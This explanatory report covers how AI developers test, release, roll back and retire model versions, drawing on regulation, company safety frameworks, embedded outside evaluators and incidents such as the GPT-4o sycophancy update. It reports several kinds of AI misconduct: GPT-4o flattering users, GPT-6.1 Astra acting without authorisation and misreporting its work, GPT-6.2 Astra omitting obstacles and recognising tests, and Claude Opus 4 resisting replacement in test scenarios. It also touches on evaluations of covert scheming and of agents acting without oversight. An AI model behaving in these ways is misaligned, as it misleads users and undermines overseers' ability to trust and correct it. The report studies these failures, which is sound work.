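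Testing before each update can catch a failure before it reaches users. If every failure starts with an update and updates come every T days, users are exposed to a failure for T(1/p − 1) days on average, half an interval less than with tests on fixed dates. For monthly updates and p = 0.5, that is 30 days instead of 45. But Northwind rents its model, so it can only test before updates that the provider announces. Testing only at updates also misses changes outside the model, such as a new method of attack. And somebody has to decide what counts as an update. A new line in a system prompt may not look like one, but such a line helped to degrade Claude Code.

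A threshold trigger starts a test when a measurement reaches a set value. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal from OpenAI's leaders that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI favours basing these levels on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is a convenient single number, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare across laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

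Another weakness of thresholds is that experts can examine the same model and disagree about whether it has crossed one, as METR and Anthropic did. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even over a period of months. A threshold for such behaviour would need frequent testing, and developers would have to revise the tests as they learned more.

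Northwind would do best to combine all three triggers. It could run its refund tests once a month and before every change it knows about, and commission a full red-team exercise if failures rise by more than normal variation or if fraud losses increase.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also combines dates, updates and measurements. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most powerful models, signatories commit to a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and to lighter evaluations at trigger points that they define themselves, for example by time, training compute or stage of development.

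The developer also writes a report for each model that explains why the risks are acceptable and names foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The code's examples of what could do so include further post-training, new tools, more computation at the time of use, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. If the developer is making a deliberate change, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the change to customers. The developer also sends the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed.

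Under these rules, an evaluation can expire even if the model's weights stay the same. The rules' main weakness is the word "materially", because the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material and has a commercial reason to call it minor.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on updates to trigger reporting. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law leaves large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer could therefore make twenty small updates that together have a large effect, though none counts as substantial. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full report would close this gap.

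SB 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they submit in writing, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law sets no interval for retesting an unchanged model that is already on the market.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get future changes authorised in advance, so that they don't have to apply again when they make them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that detects strokes might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the software still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of scans.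 The plan would not cover a version that also looks for tumours.

The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices allows plans to include changes that software makes automatically, so this approach could in principle cover a model that learns during use. It works best for a product with a narrow purpose, because nobody can list in advance every behaviour of a general assistant that a refresh might affect. Northwind could write a similar plan for its refund chatbot, with fixed limits on wrongly granted and wrongly refused refunds.

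### What the companies have promised

Leading developers originally tied evaluations to the growth of training compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for tests after a fourfold increase or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods.

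These numbers made it easy to see whether a test was overdue, but training compute has become a weaker guide to capability as more progress comes from longer reasoning and the software around the model. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind promised regular evaluation but set no compute multiple or time interval. OpenAI's April 2025 version covered new frontier models, smaller updates with an unexpected jump in capability, and changes in deployment, such as releasing the weights, that make earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable.

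By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework again, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capability. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% more computation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. A change of setting triggers these reviews, because the model gains access to more people and systems even if its weights stay the same.

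OpenAI also wants checks to begin before a model is finished. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company says it is working towards this and expects to revise its initial guidelines.

Anthropic now relies more on dates. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the February 2026 version of the policy introduced risk reports every three to six months, which cover the company's overall risk and supplement its existing reports. Mowshowitz treats the policy as a plan, not a commitment, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic has already amended it, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists changes to two capability thresholds and to the dates that the reports cover.

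The February version also weakened the commitment to act on a bad result. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it had classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Retesting promptly is less useful if the company may continue development regardless of the result.

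Automation may make frequent testing more practical. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated red-teaming system for its biological-weapons filters and compared it with the outside researchers it rewarded for finding weaknesses between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all those researchers combined, and Anthropic marked that goal as completed in October. If the result carries over to other risks, then after every update a developer could run a search that previously took hundreds of people several months.

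### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators can see updates before release and examine models that are never released to the public. This could shorten the delay between a change to a model and an independent assessment of it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly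 question. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

Anthropic supplied unreleased data and interviews with staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details could have helped others speed up their own development. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

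OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
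- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is "not comparable" to that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, criticises the assessments' narrow scope and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx adds that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies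 that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The restrictions on publication limit what the public can learn about future models. Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but its public report can cover only released models. If it finds a serious fault in the internal model, the full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and customers may encounter the fault in a later release without knowing about it. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. Both groups can report that restrictions affected their conclusions.

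The pilots are also short compared with the life of a model. Transluce's lasts six weeks from early December, with a second assessment of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. Apollo's lasts four months, which is longer than the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so at that pace a developer could replace a model before an assessment of it was complete.

Evaluators can assess the company as well as the model. Findings about how well a company monitors its agents or responds to warnings may remain useful after it replaces a model, provided that its procedures stay the same. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside several companies could have started operating without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whatever the companies release in between. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's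 four assessments will check whether the company follows its own safety procedures.

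## Releasing, rolling back and retiring versions

After an update passes its tests, the developer still has to decide who gets it first, what would justify withdrawing it, and how long to keep the old version available. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well on most of its tests and finished rolling out in two days, but the company began to remove it three days later.

### From a finished update to full use

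Large providers release an update in roughly these steps:

1. **Combine the changes.** Teams develop and test small changes separately, such as newer data or a new reward in reinforcement learning. The developer then trains one model that includes all the changes that looked good.
2. **Run blocking tests.** The combined model can't go further unless it passes these. Other tests only inform the decision.
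3. **Try it on a few users.** In an A/B test, a small random group gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one, and the developer compares how the two groups rate and use it.
4. **Roll it out in stages.** The share of users on the new version rises, for example from 1% to 10% to 100%, with a pause at each level (a soak period) so that problems have time to appear.
5. **Monitor and, if necessary, roll back.** Rolling back means sending users to the previous version again, so the provider must keep that version ready to run on enough servers.

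A developer can also stage a release by choosing who gets access. OpenAI (2024) traces its use of "staged release" to GPT-2 in 2019, when it published a family of models gradually and looked for misuse before releasing the full weights. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI limited the model at first to businesses, so that they could fix security weaknesses before others could use it to find them. This kind of staging reduces misuse, but it's a poor way to find everyday faults, because use by corporate security teams won't reveal much about how a model responds to a lonely teenager.

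### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest public account of a failed release. The release combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

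The resulting model was too agreeable. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting this tendency. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made the problem worse.

Changes to a reward that are harmless separately can together make training favour flattery. Suppose the existing reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. With any one change, the honest reply still scores 0.6 points higher, but with all three, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, so training favours it.

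Ten changes can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, too many to test. A developer could instead train one version with all ten changes and ten more that each leave out one. That would usually show which change is decisive, although eleven training runs are expensive.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

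OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Stopping the rollout at 5% of them would have limited exposure to about 25 million. But OpenAI would have had to notice the problem in that 5%, and its A/B test on a small group had already shown favorable results.

The rollback restored the whole earlier model, so it presumably removed the newer data as well. A developer who updates a model's knowledge and personality in the same release can't easily withdraw one change and keep the other.

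### What each check missed

| Check | Result in April 2025 | What it could not show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good | Sycophancy, which no deployment test measured |
| Safety evaluations | No reason to block the launch | Harm to well-meaning users from excessive agreement, since the tests mostly covered malicious ones |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version | Whether replies that pleased users were good for them |
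| Hands-on expert testing | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | How serious the problem was, or how common |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had just trained the model to improve. The model was therefore likely to score well on that measure whether or not its replies had improved. A measure not used in training, such as whether users still thought the advice was good a month later, would have been more informative.

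The expert testers came closest to catching the fault. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable numbers and chose to launch. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, considers that decision the biggest mistake.

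OpenAI's decision to release the update despite testers' unease was wrong in hindsight. Whether it was unreasonable at the time depends on how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI doesn't give that figure. If testers object to half of all updates, a company can't let every objection block a launch. It could find out how often their unease is misplaced by recording each tester's verdict before release and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

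OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B results look good. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes run an early trial for volunteers. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It said it would announce even subtle updates in future, with their known limitations.

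### When the weights were not at fault

Anthropic has published two accounts of periods when Claude got worse although nobody had changed its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the infrastructure that runs the models:

- From 5 August 2025 a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this much worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16%.
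- On 25 August a faulty setting on one type of chip began to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai characters in the reply.
- New code for choosing tokens, also deployed in late August, triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration.

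The compiler bug dated back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally went missing and added a workaround. The following August they fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision between two parts of the calculation, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a worse fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on details such as how many requests the chips were processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method, although it was slightly slower.

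The company already tried changes on small "canary" groups before deploying them widely, but neither this nor its evaluations caught the faults. Rare failures are hard to detect from averages. Suppose 80% of replies are normally good, but only 60% are good when a request is misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall share of good replies falls by 0.16 percentage points. In a sample of 10,000 requests, chance alone typically moves that share by 0.4 points, so the drop would go unnoticed. If 16% are misrouted, the share falls by 3.2 points, which is easy to detect.

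Counting a specific symptom works much better. An English reply should almost never contain stray Thai characters, so even a few cases in 10,000 are alarming. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users.

The routing error also affected people unevenly, which the average didn't show. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a long run of bad replies while others saw nothing wrong. Reasonable privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them find the cause.

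In spring 2026, a bug in Claude Code kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic says that two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made the bug hard to reproduce. It also appeared only in sessions left idle, which a quick test would never include. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

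Engineers discovered that the limit on reply length was doing harm when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic now plans to do this for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will also have more of its staff use the version that customers have, and will use soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable.

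User feedback misled OpenAI in April 2025, but in both of Anthropic's cases users correctly reported problems when the company's own tests had found little wrong. This may be because people notice when a coding assistant forgets what it was doing, since their program breaks, but are much less likely to notice when a reply agrees with them too readily. Complaints are therefore good evidence that something is broken, but the fact that users like an update is only weak evidence that it is safe.

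### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

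GPT-6.1 Astra improved on "laziness" but fell short on authorisation and on reporting its work, and these faults may be closely related to the improvement. In LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding laziness, meaning that a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. If an agent can't open a file it needs, a lazy agent stops, while an overeager one looks for another account that has access. Training that rewards only finished tasks will favour the overeager agent, and Astra's results fit this pattern.

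In this case OpenAI let a behavioural problem block a launch, as it had promised to do after the GPT-4o episode. That promise may not be the main reason. By September the company was also dealing with several lawsuits and its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and its leaders were publicly calling for slower development.

Shelving a model before release avoids the disruption of withdrawing it later, because nobody has built anything on it yet. But it doesn't remove the risks of using models inside the company. According to Mint, many of the publicly known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never intended to release.

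Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the shelved model's base and put it through more reinforcement learning. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. That is uncomfortably close to one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than GPT-6.1, which this comparison doesn't include. It also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, which makes its similar scores less reassuring.

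### Snapshots and moving names

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name and all intended to change the model's personality and helpfulness. Businesses that use a model through an API can often choose between a name whose underlying model may change and a snapshot, whose weights stay fixed.

With a moving name, Northwind's refund chatbot gets newer knowledge and fixes without any work by Northwind, and the provider has only one version to run. But Northwind has to keep retesting, because the chatbot could change on any day. If an update makes it refund too much, Northwind loses the money.

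A snapshot lets Northwind test the next version alongside the current one and switch when it is ready. Until then, the provider has to run both versions, and Northwind keeps the old one's faults. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-4o showed none of the improvement that ChatGPT-5 made between August and October 2025.

Staying on a snapshot also only postpones the work of switching. Instructions written around one model's habits may not suit its successor, and after a year on a snapshot Northwind would have to handle all the changes at once. Even Anthropic needed several weeks to adapt Claude Code to Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and the harmful limit on reply length was part of that preparation.

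A snapshot also keeps only the weights constant. The faults of August 2025 were in the servers and software that ran Claude, so a snapshot of Sonnet 4 would not have protected customers from them. Northwind would still need to run some tests on a snapshot. A sensible compromise would be to serve customers from the snapshot and regularly run a few hundred stored requests through the moving name, to learn early what the next switch will involve.

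### Retiring old versions

Every snapshot is eventually retired. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. So many users objected that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days, and it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The episode is hard to judge because some of what people missed may have been the agreeable manner that made GPT-4o risky for others. A chatbot's flattery and its sudden removal can both harm someone who relies on it for emotional support.

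The main argument for retiring models is cost. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) states that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a post about this policy, asks how OpenAI can offer about a hundred models through its API. This fairly challenges the idea that a company can't afford to keep old models, though it doesn't show that keeping them is cheap.

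Keeping old models available requires maintenance as well as computing power. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, so if it kept ten models on all three, an infrastructure change could require up to 30 separate checks. It rolled back the faulty token-selection code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September 2025, but did not do so for the older Opus 3 until 12 September, after noticing users' reports.

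Anthropic acknowledges that some users find a particular model especially useful or appealing even when newer ones are more capable. Researchers also need old models for comparison. When a new test reveals a fault, they have to run earlier versions to find out when it first appeared.

Anthropic also gives a safety reason. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes resorted to seriously misaligned behaviour when the scenario left no ethical option. The company's most speculative concern is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

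Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Before a model retires, staff will interview it about its development and use and record any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. Anthropic hopes this will make replacement less troubling to models and so reduce misbehaviour in response to it, but presents no experiment to test that.

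Preserving a retired model's weights lets Anthropic bring the model back later, but it doesn't help a business whose chatbot stops working on the retirement date. To reproduce the old behaviour, Anthropic would also need the old system prompt and compatible software.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company formally retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of claude.ai and, on request, through the API. Anthropic chose it partly because many users and researchers were fond of it. The company has not committed to doing the same for every other model.

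A published retirement date gives customers time to prepare, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will stay available until then. Anthropic had promised not to retire Claude Fable 5 for at least a year, but three days after its release the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Two weeks later it could offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, but Fable 5 was still unavailable. A business that depends on one provider's model therefore needs a tested replacement even when retirement is a year away.

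### Open weights cannot be recalled

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the weights were on servers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that ability. In summer 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model for more safety tests, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

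If OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update as downloadable weights, it could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it couldn't have made them. Likewise, an update that removes dangerous knowledge or someone's home address reaches only those who install the new weights. The developer also can't monitor downloaded weights for misuse. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI describes working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models, and argues that this would often have been impossible if the hackers had held the weights.

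A business may choose an open model mainly for its permanence. If Northwind runs its refund chatbot on its own copy, no provider can change or retire the weights, but Northwind has to pay for the servers, correct stale facts and repair faults itself.

The developer has to do its staged testing before it releases the weights. Until then, it can offer the model through an API, watch how people use it and withdraw it if necessary.
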